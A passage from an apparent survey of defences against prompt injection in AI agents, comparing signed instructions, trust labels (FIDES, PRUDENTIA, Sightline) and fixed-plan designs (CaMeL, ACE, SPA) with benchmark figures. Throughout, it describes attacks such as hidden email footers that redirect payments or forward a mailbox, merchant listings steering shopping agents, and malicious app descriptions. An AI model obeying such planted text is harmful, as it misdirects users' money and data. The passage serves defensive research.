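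Signing worked very well against tampering in transit. When a script altered a requirement after the first model had written the list, Qwen3-8B produced unsafe outcomes in 79.2% of runs with unsigned lists and in none with signed ones. It also completed none of the tasks with signed lists, because the system detected the forgery and stopped.

The researchers then added one hostile line to the text that the first model read before signing. The share of unsafe outcomes with signed lists rose in all three of the main models:

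| Model | No attack | One injected line before signing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.6% | 37.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11.1% | 63.9% |
| gemma-4-12b | 16.7% | 97.2% |

Every unsafe outcome under this attack came from a list that was already corrupt when the code signed it. Chen and colleagues write, "The signature authenticated the attacker's version of the requirement". The quotation check could not catch the hostile line, because it was now part of the text and the model could quote it accurately. In separate runs without this attack, the researchers gave Qwen3-8B a correct list, and it produced no unsafe outcomes, even when they injected instructions at later stages.

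These are small models on synthetic tasks, and a stronger model would probably ignore the hostile line more often. But the protection would then rely on the model's judgement, contrary to the advice in premise 1.

Code can also inspect the list before signing it. Chen and colleagues tested checks such as whether the list has an entry covering each word like "must" in the request. These checks blocked every unsafe outcome from the injected line, but also refused 45.8%, 11.1% and 22.2% of harmless requests in the three models. The share of tasks completed correctly fell by only 8.3, 2.8 and 0 percentage points, so most of the refused requests would have failed anyway. The researchers based the checks' word list partly on their own attack templates and describe the result as a best case.

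The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which is meant for real use, has the same weakness. It requires three signed documents for a purchase, covering the user's intent, the cart and the payment. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, found that text in a merchant's product listing could steer shopping agents into purchases the user didn't want while every signature remained valid. In tests on Google's Flash-Lite models, one attack produced carts that didn't match what the user had seen in 56% of trials. Another moved the agent to a more expensive product in 73.3% of trials. The second attack used a factual claim and no instruction, so a well-trained model had no command to refuse.

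AP2's security document describes preventing prompt injection as "infeasible" and relies on constraints, such as a list of allowed payees or a price range, to limit the damage a manipulated agent can do. Yet Louck and colleagues found no constraints in the sample agent for purchases with the user present, although its signatures were in place.

### What identity checks add to policy

In *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI*, Ali, Mavroeidis and colleagues (2026) measured how many attacks each kind of check stops. They generated 2,000 synthetic requests, including 1,093 attacks from eight families, and turned on the checks one layer at a time.

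| Checks in force | Attacks blocked | Share of 1,093 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for each role | 737 | 67.4% |
| Also separation between customers | 790 | 72.3% |
| Also a wider policy and a risk score | 815 | 74.6% |
| Also signed credentials | 823 | 75.3% |

The signatures stopped eight more attacks, a difference of 0.73 percentage points, all involving compromised credentials. Six carried a signature made with an attacker's key, and two used a credential taken from another request. The other layers had already blocked 93 of the 101 compromised-credential attacks. Signing caused no additional false denials, whereas the policy layer wrongly refused 26 of 555 legitimate requests.

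Prompt injection still succeeded in 46.6% of cases. Memory poisoning, which plants false content in an agent's stored notes, succeeded in 57.9%. The signatures did not change either rate. Each successful request had a valid identity and was for a tool and data that the requester was allowed to use.

The percentages are weak evidence about real attacks, because the requests were structured records with no text for a model to read, and a collection with more forged credentials would have made signatures look more useful. The size of the gain is less informative than the finding that signatures caught only false identities.

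Ali and colleagues also tested a form of signing weaker than authenticated prompts. Their credential covers the requester's role, customer and request number, but not the operation. Their prototype would accept an exact copy of a valid request, whereas Rajagopalan and Rao's design would detect the copy by its sequence number. With either design, an attacker who stole a key could do anything the policy permits.

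In a separate test on AgentDojo, Ali and colleagues used no signatures and instead checked what each call would do. Every destination, such as an email address or bank account, had to appear in the user's request or in the organisation's directory. Deletions, password changes and other high-risk actions needed a matching word in the request. The researchers replayed the benchmark's reference calls, as if the agent obeyed every injection completely. The rules blocked the attack in 523 of the 588 cases where the attacker wanted to change or send something (88.9%), and allowed all the necessary calls in 91 of the 97 user tasks. Another 361 cases could not be scored, mostly because AgentDojo supplies no reference calls for them.

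The attacks that got through used acceptable destinations, for example by sending a phishing link to a real colleague. In five of the six tasks that the rules wrongly stopped, the agent had to invite a new person whose address it had read on a web page. The rules could wrongly stop Ana's invoice in the same way. They would stop the agent from sending the mailbox to a stranger and would refuse a thief's account number in a forged invoice, but they would also refuse Ana's real account number unless the firm's directory already contained it.

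## Trust labels that follow data through the model

Trust labels track what the agent has read, such as Ana's email, which signed chains leave out. The harness marks each piece of data as trusted or untrusted when it arrives, and the gate allows an action only if everything that could have influenced the decision came from trusted sources. Security researchers call this information-flow control. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) describes FIDES, a leading version for agents.

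A trusted label shows only that no outsider could have influenced an action, not that the user wanted it. A signed chain, by contrast, can show that the action leads back to the user's request. As Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, label tracking gives no protection against a model that misreads a request or invents a fact, so an agent that deletes the wrong file by its own mistake still passes the gate.

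### Two labels and a policy

The simplest scheme has two labels, T for trusted and U for untrusted. Their order, T ⊑ U, means that trusted data may flow into untrusted places but not the reverse. An operation called the join, written ⊔, gives the label of anything made from two pieces of data:

T ⊔ T = T, T ⊔ U = U, U ⊔ U = U.

A result is untrusted if any of its inputs is untrusted. The two labels, trusted and untrusted, with their order and join, are the smallest useful case of Denning's lattice.

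The same method can protect secrets. Each document's label lists who may read it, and joining labels keeps only the readers that all the sources share. If the finance and legal teams may read one document, and the legal and sales teams may read another, only the legal team may read a summary of both.

The agent's conversation also has a label, the join of the labels of all its messages:

ℓ(context) = ℓ(*m*₁) ⊔ ℓ(*m*₂) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(*m*ₙ).

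The operator's instructions and the user's request normally start as T, and a tool result carries the label of its source. Whatever the model writes takes the label of the whole context. Suppose the model now proposes a call to a tool *f* with arguments *a*₁ to *a*ₖ. If the call is consequential, the integrity policy allows it only when

ℓ(*f*) ⊔ ℓ(*a*₁) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(*a*ₖ) = T,

where ℓ(*f*) is the label of the context in which the model chose the tool. Reading and searching are usually exempt. Kolluri and colleagues use a looser form in which the operator specifies which arguments have to be trusted. Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026), in *FLOWSH*, extend the labels to shell commands and files.

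The term ℓ(*f*) accounts for choices based on tainted data, which Perl's taint mode ignores. When an agent reads an email and then picks one of two tools, its context is untrusted, so the choice is too. *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that keep data between requests, tracks such choices explicitly by joining each step's inputs with a label for the circumstances in which the step runs. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal model of agent programs, warns that a tracker that ignores these choices gives its weakest guarantee where data and control are interchangeable, as they are in a language model's input.

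Costa and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for secrets. Their tracker stops labelled data from flowing directly to an unauthorized reader, but someone who watches which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may still infer something about the secret. The system could prevent this only by forbidding nearly every visible action once the agent had read a secret.

### One email and the whole conversation

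Ana's invoice shows how fast the label rises.

| Event | Label of the new message | Context label afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The user types "Pay the invoice Ana sent me" | T | T |
| The agent asks the mail tool to search the inbox | T | T |
| The mail tool returns Ana's email | U | U |
| The agent proposes to pay €480 | U | U |

The gate blocks the payment because the agent chose it with an untrusted email in its context. It would also block the agent from following the instruction in the footer to forward the mailbox. The old low-water-mark model would give the same outcome if it treated the conversation as the program.

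If the user now typed "yes, pay €480 to that account", the new message would be trusted, but the email would still be in the conversation, so the combined label would still be U (T ⊔ U = U). The payment would fail again unless the harness had a separate way to record approvals.

### Why labels spread faster in a language model

In an ordinary program, the code determines which variables enter each calculation. If a line multiplies a price by a quantity, a tainted comment field elsewhere in memory does not affect the product, so a tracker can leave the product without the taint label. A language model has no code that specifies which earlier tokens affect the next one, so a safe tracker has to assume that all of them do. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls tracking labels through language models an open problem and concludes that, for now, an output must carry the labels of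 all its inputs. *GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) calls the consequence "taint explosion".

The spread of labels gets worse in an agent loop because the model rereads the conversation at every step. An email from step 2 can still influence step 20, and everything the model writes in between goes back into the conversation with the email's label.

Label creep is the spread of restrictive labels until most of a system's data and actions carry them. It makes the labels useless for telling one action from another, though it does not make the gate less safe. Costa and colleagues measured the effect of label creep by running GPT-4o on AgentDojo's tasks with no attacker present. Turning the policy on reduced the share of completed tasks from 98.8% to 37.5% in banking and from 93.3% to 20.0% in Slack.

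### Hiding untrusted text from the planner

FIDES avoids much of this by keeping untrusted text away from the planner, the model that chooses the tools. The idea comes from Simon Willison's 2023 "Dual LLM" pattern. *System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2024) had already used two labels to keep untrusted data out of planning.

When a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the context, the harness stores the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. It does this for each field separately, so the planner can still see a trusted date when the message body is hidden. The planner can use the name in a later tool call, and the harness fills in the contents when it runs the call. If a user asks to send the top three emails to a colleague on Slack, the planner calls the mail tool, receives a name such as #emails, and passes that name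 to Slack. The planner's context stays trusted because it never reads the emails.

Many tasks need information from inside the text. For these, the planner can send a question and a variable to a second model that has no tools. The harness puts the answer in a new variable, labelled with the join of the labels on everything that went into it. An injected instruction may fool the second model, but that model can only return a bad answer. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that makes it write an empty summary.

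When the next step depends on the answer, the planner has to see it, so FIDES restricts the answer to a type, such as true or false, or one of a fixed list of options. The label also records the type, with (U, boolean) for a yes-or-no answer and (U, string) for free text. A policy can accept a consequential action after an untrusted boolean and refuse it after an untrusted string, because a boolean carries one bit and a choice among *n* options carries at most log₂ *n* bits. In one AgentDojo task, the user wants a hotel room only if the hotel's rating is above 4. The second model reads the reviews and answers "true". The planner then reads that answer, and the booking goes ahead.

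One bit is too little to carry an instruction to forward a mailbox, but it can be all an attacker needs, as with the job applicant who hides a line in a CV to get a single "yes". Twenty yes-or-no answers together can distinguish about a million messages, so a system that reveals many of them needs a limit on the total.

With these tools, the agent could handle Ana's invoice as follows:

1. The planner searches the inbox, and the harness stores Ana's message in #email.
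2. The planner asks the second model for the amount due, which goes into #amount.
3. It asks for the account number, which goes into #account.
4. It calls the bank tool with #account and #amount.

The grey line in the footer never reaches the planner, so the planner cannot follow it. The decision to pay is trusted, but both arguments are untrusted, so the policy stated above still blocks the payment. In their experiments, Costa and colleagues therefore used a version that ignores argument labels when sending money. Under that version Ana gets paid, but a thief could redirect the payment without giving the planner instructions. A footer that reads "our account number has changed" might make the second model return the thief's number, and the gate would allow the payment. The labels cannot distinguish the real number from the false one, because both come from the same untrusted email.

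The bank's request for a code would arrive as another hidden variable. The planner could have the second model classify the bank's page as "paid", "refused" or "code needed", as long as the planner had included "code needed" in the list.

### FIDES on AgentDojo

AgentDojo has no trust labels, so Costa and colleagues added them. They marked a data field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's injection tasks targets it, which made every email body untrusted. The labels therefore match exactly the fields that the benchmark's attackers write to. A real operator has to guess where attackers will write, and a field wrongly marked as trusted would let an attack reach the planner.

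In one attack, the intruder knows the names of the agent's tools and spells out the calls to make. It succeeded 152 times against GPT-4o without labels. It succeeded 21 times against FIDES with the policy switched off, because the planner could still open a hidden variable and continue. No attack succeeded with the policy on, even against an agent that had labels but hid nothing. The policy therefore provides the security, while hiding data lets the agent do some of the work that the policy would otherwise stop.

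The zero depends partly on how a successful attack is defined. AgentDojo's code counted three successes against FIDES with the policy on. Costa and colleagues inspected the recorded successes by hand and excluded three kinds: calls that the policy had blocked but the benchmark counted anyway, actions that the policy permits, and attacks that only change what the agent tells the user. One attack of the last kind makes the agent recommend a particular place as "incredibly gorgeous", which a traveller might well consider a successful attack.

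For a fixed rule, counting blocked attacks mostly checks that the software and labels are correct. The completion rates are more informative. These are averages over the four settings, with no attacker present:

| Model | No labels | Labels and policy, nothing hidden | FIDES, policy off | FIDES, policy on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84% | 42% | 61% | 50% |
| o1 | 84% | 44% | 78% | 61% |

The table shows two separate losses. GPT-4o lost about 24 percentage points when it had to work through variables, because it confused variable names or failed to use the second model consistently. OpenAI's stronger reasoning model o1 lost only 6. The policy then lowered GPT-4o's score by a further 11 points and o1's by 17. Better models should reduce the first loss but not the second, because many of the tasks require the agent to read untrusted text and then decide what to do. Costa and colleagues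 classify about 43% of the tasks in banking and Slack this way, compared with 5% in the office workspace and 10% in travel. In one banking task, for example, the agent has to read a file and change a payment according to its contents.

Travel was an exception, with GPT-4o completing 73% of tasks when data was labeled but not hidden, and 41% with FIDES, which also hides data. The policy already lets many travel tools run in an untrusted context as long as no secret leaks, so hiding the data only gave the model more ways to fail.

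Some tasks were completed more by luck than by design. In one, the user wanted a new password if the account showed a suspicious transaction. The transaction descriptions were hidden, but the amounts were trusted and visible. The planner judged a large amount suspicious and changed the password without reading the description. Because it hadn't read the description, its context stayed trusted and the change satisfied the policy.

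Costa and colleagues did not use typed answers in their experiments because they thought most of the benchmark did not need them. Typed answers might recover some of the lost work in a later test, though each answer the planner opens gives an attacker a little influence. The second model also adds steps, time and cost, which the researchers had not tried to reduce.

### A planner that knows the policy

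FIDES's planner has no information about what the gate will refuse, so it sometimes opens a variable it could have left closed, and the gate then blocks its next step. PRUDENTIA, an agent Kolluri and colleagues built on FIDES, shows the planner its context label and each tool's policy. Before opening a variable, the planner must explain why it needs the contents and list the calls it plans to make afterwards.

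Kolluri and colleagues also dispute the usual comparison with an unprotected agent. An agent that completes 84% of its tasks with no gate does so without anyone checking its calls, whereas many products ask the user to approve every consequential call. They therefore measured the share of tasks each design completes without any user approval. On AgentDojo with o3-mini, an agent that has to ask before every consequential call completed 24.3% of tasks this way. Labels alone raised this to 35.5%, FIDES to 50.1% and PRUDENTIA to 59.1%. On this measure, labels let an agent do more alone because they identify the calls that need no approval.

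PRUDENTIA's advantage is fewer interruptions. With o4-mini and unlimited approvals, it completed slightly fewer tasks than FIDES (73.2% against 75.7%) but needed about half as many approvals over the whole set (19.2 against 36.8). These counts assume that a person approves correctly each time.

Part of the saving comes from endorsement. If an email lists ten jobs, the agent can ask the user once to endorse the email instead of asking ten times to approve an action. The harness then relabels the contents as trusted, and the planner reads them without raising its context label. But if the user overlooks the grey line in Ana's email and endorses it, the gate would let the agent forward the mailbox. If the user had to approve each call, they would see the stranger's address before the mailbox was forwarded. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of endorsement prompts to future work.

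### Labels only from inputs that mattered

Systems that hide data from the model still assume that anything it does read may have influenced its output. Another approach is to find out which inputs influenced the output and pass only their labels on to it.

Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, do this without weakening the guarantee. Let *C* be all the documents in the context, *C*ₜ the trusted ones, and *y* the model's answer. The system checks whether

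score(*y* | *C*) − score(*y* | *C*ₜ) ≤ λ,

where the score is higher the more probable the model finds the answer, and λ is a small tolerance. If the answer remains about as probable without the untrusted documents, the system discards it, runs the model again on the trusted documents alone, and returns the new answer with a trusted label. The last step is what makes the method safe. Even if the check was wrong, or an attacker misled it, the returned answer cannot depend on text that the model did not receive.

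Siddiqui and colleagues wrote 40 short conversations in which an assistant uses search results. In 20 of them, the trusted result was sufficient. For example, an official page and an unknown one both gave the population of New York. The method upgraded the label in 17 of these 20 with a small Llama-2 model and in 19 with a large one. On 647 harder questions about news articles, it succeeded in 57% of cases with the small model and 39% with the large one. The check needs extra model calls, and an attacker can prevent an upgrade by adding distracting material.

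The larger limitation is that the trusted sources must contain the answer. Ana's account number appears only in her email. Without the email, the model cannot produce the payment call, so the call stays untrusted.

To relabel outputs like that one, a system would have to keep the original answer and estimate which passages influenced it. *GIF* makes this estimate by slightly altering the numbers that represent a passage inside the model and measuring, in bits, how much information the next word carries about the alteration. In an example with a manipulated CV, the injected sentence scored 82 bits, the employer's criteria 27 and the rest of the text 16. Štorek and colleagues have a machine-checked proof that their measure does not undercount influence for very small alterations, but an attacker who adds a sentence makes a large one.

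Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sightline*, prove that this gap matters. Suppose a model chooses between two outputs according to a number *u* in the input, with a score of 20*u* for the first and 0 for the second. At *u* = 1 the model is almost certain of the first output, and the sensitivity of its probability to *u* is

20 × 1/(1 + *e*²⁰) ≈ 0.00000004.

At *u* = −1 the model picks the other output, but a tracker based on sensitivity would register almost no influence from *u*, because sensitivity vanishes when the model is confident. An agent's choice of tool is often a short, confident decision. In one in five outputs from Qwen3-8B, all other tokens together had less than 1% of the probability.

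Other signals of influence have similar flaws. Attention, the weight a model gives each earlier token when it computes the next, can be almost zero for a passage even when changing that passage would change the output. Removing one passage at a time fails if an attacker writes the same instruction in two emails, because the remaining copy still works. Siddiqui and colleagues' method avoids this problem by removing all the untrusted documents together.

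Xu and colleagues therefore offer a statistical guarantee. Their tool, Sightline, learns from labelled examples which attention patterns indicate that the model used an input. It scores each input and drops the trust labels of those below a threshold. The researchers set the threshold at the *k*-th smallest score among *n* inputs known to have influenced an output, where *k* is α(*n* + 1) rounded down. A new influential input then falls below the threshold with probability at most α. With α at 1%, Sightline missed about 1% of real influences and removed 43.9% to 65.6% of the unnecessary labels, depending on the model. In a test with an agent, it removed about half of the unnecessary labels and let no attack call through.

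The 1% is an average, and it holds only if new inputs come from the same distribution as the examples. An attacker who writes text designed to score low breaks that condition. With conservative labels, an untrusted email can never produce a trusted action, however it is worded. Sightline gives up that guarantee in exchange for fewer false stops.

The gain may also be modest. In the programs that Xu and colleagues collected from public code repositories, only 12–14% of the inputs to a model had no effect on its output. The proportion may be higher for agents with long histories, but most labels in that sample spread because the data affected the result. Ana's email should influence the payment, so even a perfect tracker would mark the payment untrusted.

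*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), which addresses leaks of private data, keeps the conservative labels and adds a second check. When the labels flag an output, a separate model receives the protected records and the proposed text and returns only "SAFE" or "BLOCKED". The labels trigger this check, so an attacker cannot persuade the agent to skip it. But the verdict still depends on how a model reads text that an attacker may have influenced.

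## Plans fixed before untrusted content is read

FIDES hides untrusted text from its planner, but the planner still chooses one step at a time, so it can open a hidden variable and base the next step on the contents. In a stricter design, the planner writes all the steps before the agent reads anything except the user's request. Outside content can then supply values, such as an amount or an address, and select among alternatives already in the plan, but it cannot add a step.

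*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity, a term from software security. An agent has it if its tool calls stay within a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions.

### CaMeL's program for Ana's invoice

Researchers usually compare such designs with CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025. As *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes it, a planning model reads the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. An ordinary software interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. As in FIDES, a second model without tools reads any untrusted text and its answers go into variables, but CaMeL's planning model can never open those variables.

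For Ana's invoice, the program could look like this:

```
email   = search_inbox(sender="Ana", topic="invoice")
amount  = ask_reader("What amount is due?", email, Money)
account = ask_reader("Which account should receive it?", email, AccountNumber)
send_money(recipient=account, amount=amount)
```

The function `ask_reader` calls the second model, and its last argument gives the type of answer it must return.

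| Value | Where it came from | Who could have influenced it |
|---|---|---|
| "Ana", "invoice" | The user's request | The user |
| The two questions | The planning model, working from the request | The user |
| `email` | The mail tool | Ana, or anyone who can write to the inbox in her name |
| `amount` | The second model's reading of `email` | The same people |
| `account` | The second model's reading of `email` | The same people |

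The interpreter keeps this record in tags called capabilities, which list each value's sources and who may read it. Like trust labels, the tags pass to anything derived from the value. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short Python function that receives the tool's name, its arguments and their tags. The policy returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason.

The grey line in Ana's footer can no longer cause the mailbox to be forwarded, because the program has no step that sends mail. The program can handle the bank's request for a code only if it has a branch for it. The planning model can write that branch in advance if it predicts the request, for instance from a mention of codes in the bank tool's description. Otherwise, the program ends without paying the invoice.

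Whether the payment itself goes through depends on the policy. Nikolaou and colleagues give this rule as an example:

**AG**(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted)).

**AG** means "at every point on every possible path through the program". The rule forbids any transfer whose recipient or amount comes from an untrusted source, so it blocks the payment to Ana. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes a softer policy for email, in which the agent asks the user before sending a message unless the recipient is on a trusted list. With a similar policy for payments, the user would see the account number before any money was sent, though few people remember a supplier's account number.

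CaMeL checks each call only when the program reaches it, so a plan can fail at its last step after earlier steps have already changed something. CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, translates the program into a model of all its possible paths and checks the rules before any tool runs. If a path breaks a rule, CaMeLoT sends that path to the planning model, which can write a better plan. The check can also enforce an order of steps, such as approval before an agent cuts a computer off from the network. It assumes a loop may run any number of times, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

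### CaMeL's results on AgentDojo

Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *Kairos*, ran CaMeL on AgentDojo with three models:

| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, CaMeL | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 47.0% | 0.2% | 82.7% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 28.3% | 0.4% | 87.0% | 40.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 32.3% | 0.0% | 29.8% | 26.5% |

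The completion rates are for runs without an attack. In a separate run for *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL completed 29 of the 97 user tasks, and none of the 629 attacks against it succeeded.

In both cases the researchers were comparing CaMeL with their own defence, so they had little reason to tune CaMeL. Hempel and colleagues also had nobody approve blocked calls, so calls that CaMeL could have referred to the user counted as refused. A deployment with an attentive user would complete more tasks. The security result is more solid because it held in both runs and for all three models in the table. CaMeL also uses nearly three times as many tokens as an ordinary agent. Hempel and colleagues left it out of their tests on AgentDyn, Li and colleagues' suite of changeable tasks, because CaMeL fixes its program before the task begins.

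### ACE: planning without seeing the installed apps

CaMeL's planning model treats the descriptions of the tools it may call as trusted input. That is reasonable if the operator wrote them, but less so if the user installs apps made by strangers. *ACE* (Li, Mallick and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated the danger on an earlier system, IsolateGPT. A user asked for the fare between two streets and had two apps that could calculate it, MetroHail and QuickRide. QuickRide's description contained an instruction to leave MetroHail out of the plan. The planner followed it, so the user saw only QuickRide's fare.

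ACE, short for Abstract-Concrete-Execute, therefore makes its plan without any information about the installed apps. Asked to load a file and summarise it, the planning model invents two abstract apps, DocumentLoader and TextSummarizer. Each has a description and fixed types for its inputs and output. The model then writes a program that calls them:

```
doc = DocumentLoader(filename="file.txt")
res = TextSummarizer(text=doc)
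display(res)
```

A later stage looks for installed apps that can do these jobs. It discards apps whose descriptions are too different in meaning. Then a model separately judges each remaining pair of one abstract app and one installed app, so QuickRide's description cannot affect the decision about MetroHail. If the two apps in a pair use different formats, the model also writes a small translation between the formats.

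Before running the plan, ACE checks where information would flow. The user states how sensitive the request is, and each app has a clearance. In one example, a plan loads financial data and passes it to an email app with clearance only for personal data, so ACE rejects the plan. Loops make such leaks harder to spot:

```
a = ""
repeat 4 times:
    network_send(a)
    a = load_bank_details()
```

The first pass through the loop sends an empty string, and the second sends the bank details. ACE finds the leak by following the labels around the loop until they stop changing. These clearances protect secrets but do not check whether an account number is the right one.

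ACE then runs each app in its own container and checks that the app's output has the declared type. In one test, QuickRide returned an instruction to report an inflated fare for MetroHail. ACE showed MetroHail's real fare and a type error for QuickRide.

When ACE was tested on InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 injection cases, no attacker's app ran, whichever models did the planning. ACE called the app the task needed in 83.6% of cases with GPT-4o and 60.7% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, an attacker's app ran in 3 of 2,000 trials. Li, Mallick and colleagues do not count these as violations, because the injected text had no effect and the app's description suited the task. That is fair as far as the plan is concerned, but a malicious app with a plausible description can still be included in the plan and return false data of the right type.

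Neither benchmark checks whether the final answer is correct. A third benchmark, made up of typing exercises and database questions, does check, and ACE with GPT-4.1 got between 80% and 95% right.

### SPA: what the label checks cost

*SPA* (August 2026) combines a fixed plan with trust labels. Its experiments run with the label checks on and off, so readers can see the checks' drawbacks. The planner is gpt-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, set to high reasoning effort. The system calls it once per request, and it must return a complete plan built from six kinds of step: retrieve a stored result, call a tool, query a model that has no tools, show something to the user, branch, or loop. Arguments can only be fixed values or earlier results, with no calculation, so software can tell exactly what each step depends on.

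The software checks labels much as FIDES does, but it checks the whole plan before any tool runs. It rejects the entire plan if even one untrusted argument would go to a tool that requires trusted input. The planner cannot try again after a rejection, because it could keep changing an unsafe plan until the check accepted it.

The researchers tested on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks and 949 attack cases, using an attack that draws on the correct sequence of tool calls. They also tried planning with invented tools, as in ACE.

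| Tools the planner sees | Label checks | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installed | Off | 53.0% | 54.7% | 0.4% |
| Installed | On | 29.0% | 29.5% | 0.0% |
| Invented | Off | 14.1% | 11.7% | 0.0% |
| Invented | On | 6.7% | 8.9% | 0.0% |

With installed tools and no label checks, four attacks succeeded, all on the same banking task. The checks stopped those four but cut the share of completed tasks from 53.0% to 29.0%. With the checks on, the share of trials that reached execution fell from about 81% to about 37%, and about 53% stopped on an integrity check.

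The typical failure was a step like the payment to Ana, which passed untrusted output from one tool to another that required more trusted input. Such a plan can fail even when it contains exactly the steps the user wanted.

The comparison does not include an ordinary agent running the same model, so it doesn't show how many attacks the fixed plan stopped and how many would have failed against gpt-5.4-nano anyway. The downside of the label checks is clearer, because the first two rows differ only in those checks.

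Planning with invented tools failed for a different reason. The software could not match an invented tool to an installed one in about 75% of those trials. ACE did much better in its own tests, but it used larger models and mostly simpler tasks.

*SPA* also covers successive requests. Suppose the user asks the agent on Monday to note the details of Ana's invoice and on Tuesday to pay it. Tuesday's plan depends on what the agent stored, but the stored text may contain an injection. SPA therefore shows Tuesday's planner only the type of the stored data and a description that Monday's planner wrote. The plan loads the value itself when it runs, and the value keeps its original label.

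To test this, the researchers split each AgentDojo task into two to five requests:

| Configuration | Tasks completed, no attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Planner sees stored values, no label checks | 65.9% | 0.6% |
| Planner sees descriptions only, no label checks | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Planner sees descriptions only, label checks on | 35.3% | 0.2% |

Hiding the stored values reduced performance only slightly, but the label checks again reduced it a lot, stopping about 45% of trials. The remaining 0.2% attack success rate comes from two travel runs that AgentDojo marked as successful attacks although SPA had rejected the plan, so the checks probably let no attacks through.

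When an earlier request had stored the result that a later one needed, the later plan retrieved it in 95.4% of cases without the checks and 89.9% with them. Counting cases with nothing stored as failures lowers the rates to 80.1% and 73.4%. The researchers acknowledge that the attack was a weak test of delayed injection, because it mainly targets what tools return during the current request. When plans were based on invented tools, at most 13% of tasks succeeded.

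### The right step with the wrong value

A fixed plan alone does not protect Ana's payment from a false account number. The program already calls `send_money`, so a thief doesn't need to add that call. Willison describes the same weakness in his Dual LLM pattern. In his example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, using the address in some meeting notes. An attacker who can influence the notes changes the address, and the document goes to the attacker even though every step ran as planned. CaMeL's tags and policies are meant to prevent this kind of attack.

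*Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes control-flow hijacking, in which an attacker adds operations, from outcome manipulation, in which an attacker changes the result of the user's task. The paper's web agent, Baya, protects only against hijacking. It writes a program before visiting the website and may repair the program if it fails. It receives only restricted error messages for repairs, because a full message could carry an attacker's text back to the planner.

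Protecting only the steps did not reduce task completion. Baya completed 77.8% of 581 web tasks, while an ordinary agent completed 66.7% with the same website functions and 55.1% with only a browser. On a security benchmark called WASP, no attack on Baya succeeded, compared with 16.2% and 25.5% for the ordinary agents. But the researchers had to document each website's functions by hand, and the guarantee doesn't cover a seller who tricks the agent into buying a counterfeit. The tasks also suited fixed plans. According to an earlier analysis that Chow and colleagues cite, no task in the original version of the web-task benchmark takes its steps from untrusted content. Baya could not carry out a request that does, such as finding the boss's email and following the instructions in it.

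A result from Hempel and colleagues also suggests that the value checks cause most of the drop in completed tasks. They tested a strict version of their defence, which lets the agent plan as it goes but refuses any action its policy cannot approve, usually because a value has no trusted source. With GPT-4.1 on AgentDojo, this version completed 42.7% of tasks, close to CaMeL's 38.0%.

Values can also determine which branch of a plan runs. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, applied CaMeL's approach to agents that work by looking at a screen and clicking. These agents' plans need about 40 branches on average, compared with fewer than four on AgentDojo, because so much can appear on a screen. One common branch closes a cookie notice if there is one. An advertiser can disguise an advert as a cookie notice, and the agent then clicks on it without leaving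 its plan. It is hard to write a policy for clicks because the same call can close a notice or open a malicious site.

Payments are easier, because a rule can refer to the recipient. *NOMOS* (2026) tested rules for tool calls on 432 attack cases. In 183 of them, the agent tried to make a call containing the attacker's account or credentials, and the rules blocked every such call. They even stopped a $0 transfer with stolen data in its memo field, because the recipient was unknown. Such a rule will also refuse payments to a new supplier, as would the directory check that Ali and colleagues tested.

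Checking only where a value came from does not catch a wrong value from a trusted source. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes 50 attacks of this kind. In one, the value is the legal team's address from the company directory, although the user had asked for their manager. A check on origin alone let all 50 through. A check modelled on CaMeL, which required every value to appear word for word in the request, blocked all 50 but also refused 16 of 50 legitimate tasks, in which the user had referred to a person or web service by another name. The paper's proposed system looks up such names in a registry and made no errors on either set. In a separate test with 30 legitimate requests, a version that refused whatever it could not resolve completed 14, while a version that asked the user completed 28, assuming the user always answers correctly.

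A policy can also treat arguments differently according to their role. *Standing, Not Truth* (2026) discusses a design in which a web page may supply the body of an email but never its recipient. This works when the user has named the recipient. But if a programmer tells an agent to "add one dependency" (an outside software package) without naming it, the agent has to get the package's name from somewhere else.

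Ana's account number is a similar case, because the user never typed it. To tell her number from a thief's, the gate needs a source that the thief cannot write to, such as the bank's record of an earlier payment to her. If the user has never paid Ana before, somebody will have to phone her to confirm the number.

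## Reconstructing where an action came from

Signed instructions, hidden variables and fixed plans all require rebuilding the agent, which an operator using somebody else's agent usually can't do. Other designs leave how the agent works largely unchanged and infer the lineage of its actions from outside. They compare texts, prompt the model to name its sources, examine finished logs, or track what programs do to files. Each method sometimes misses real links and sometimes reports false ones.

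### Approvals and matching text

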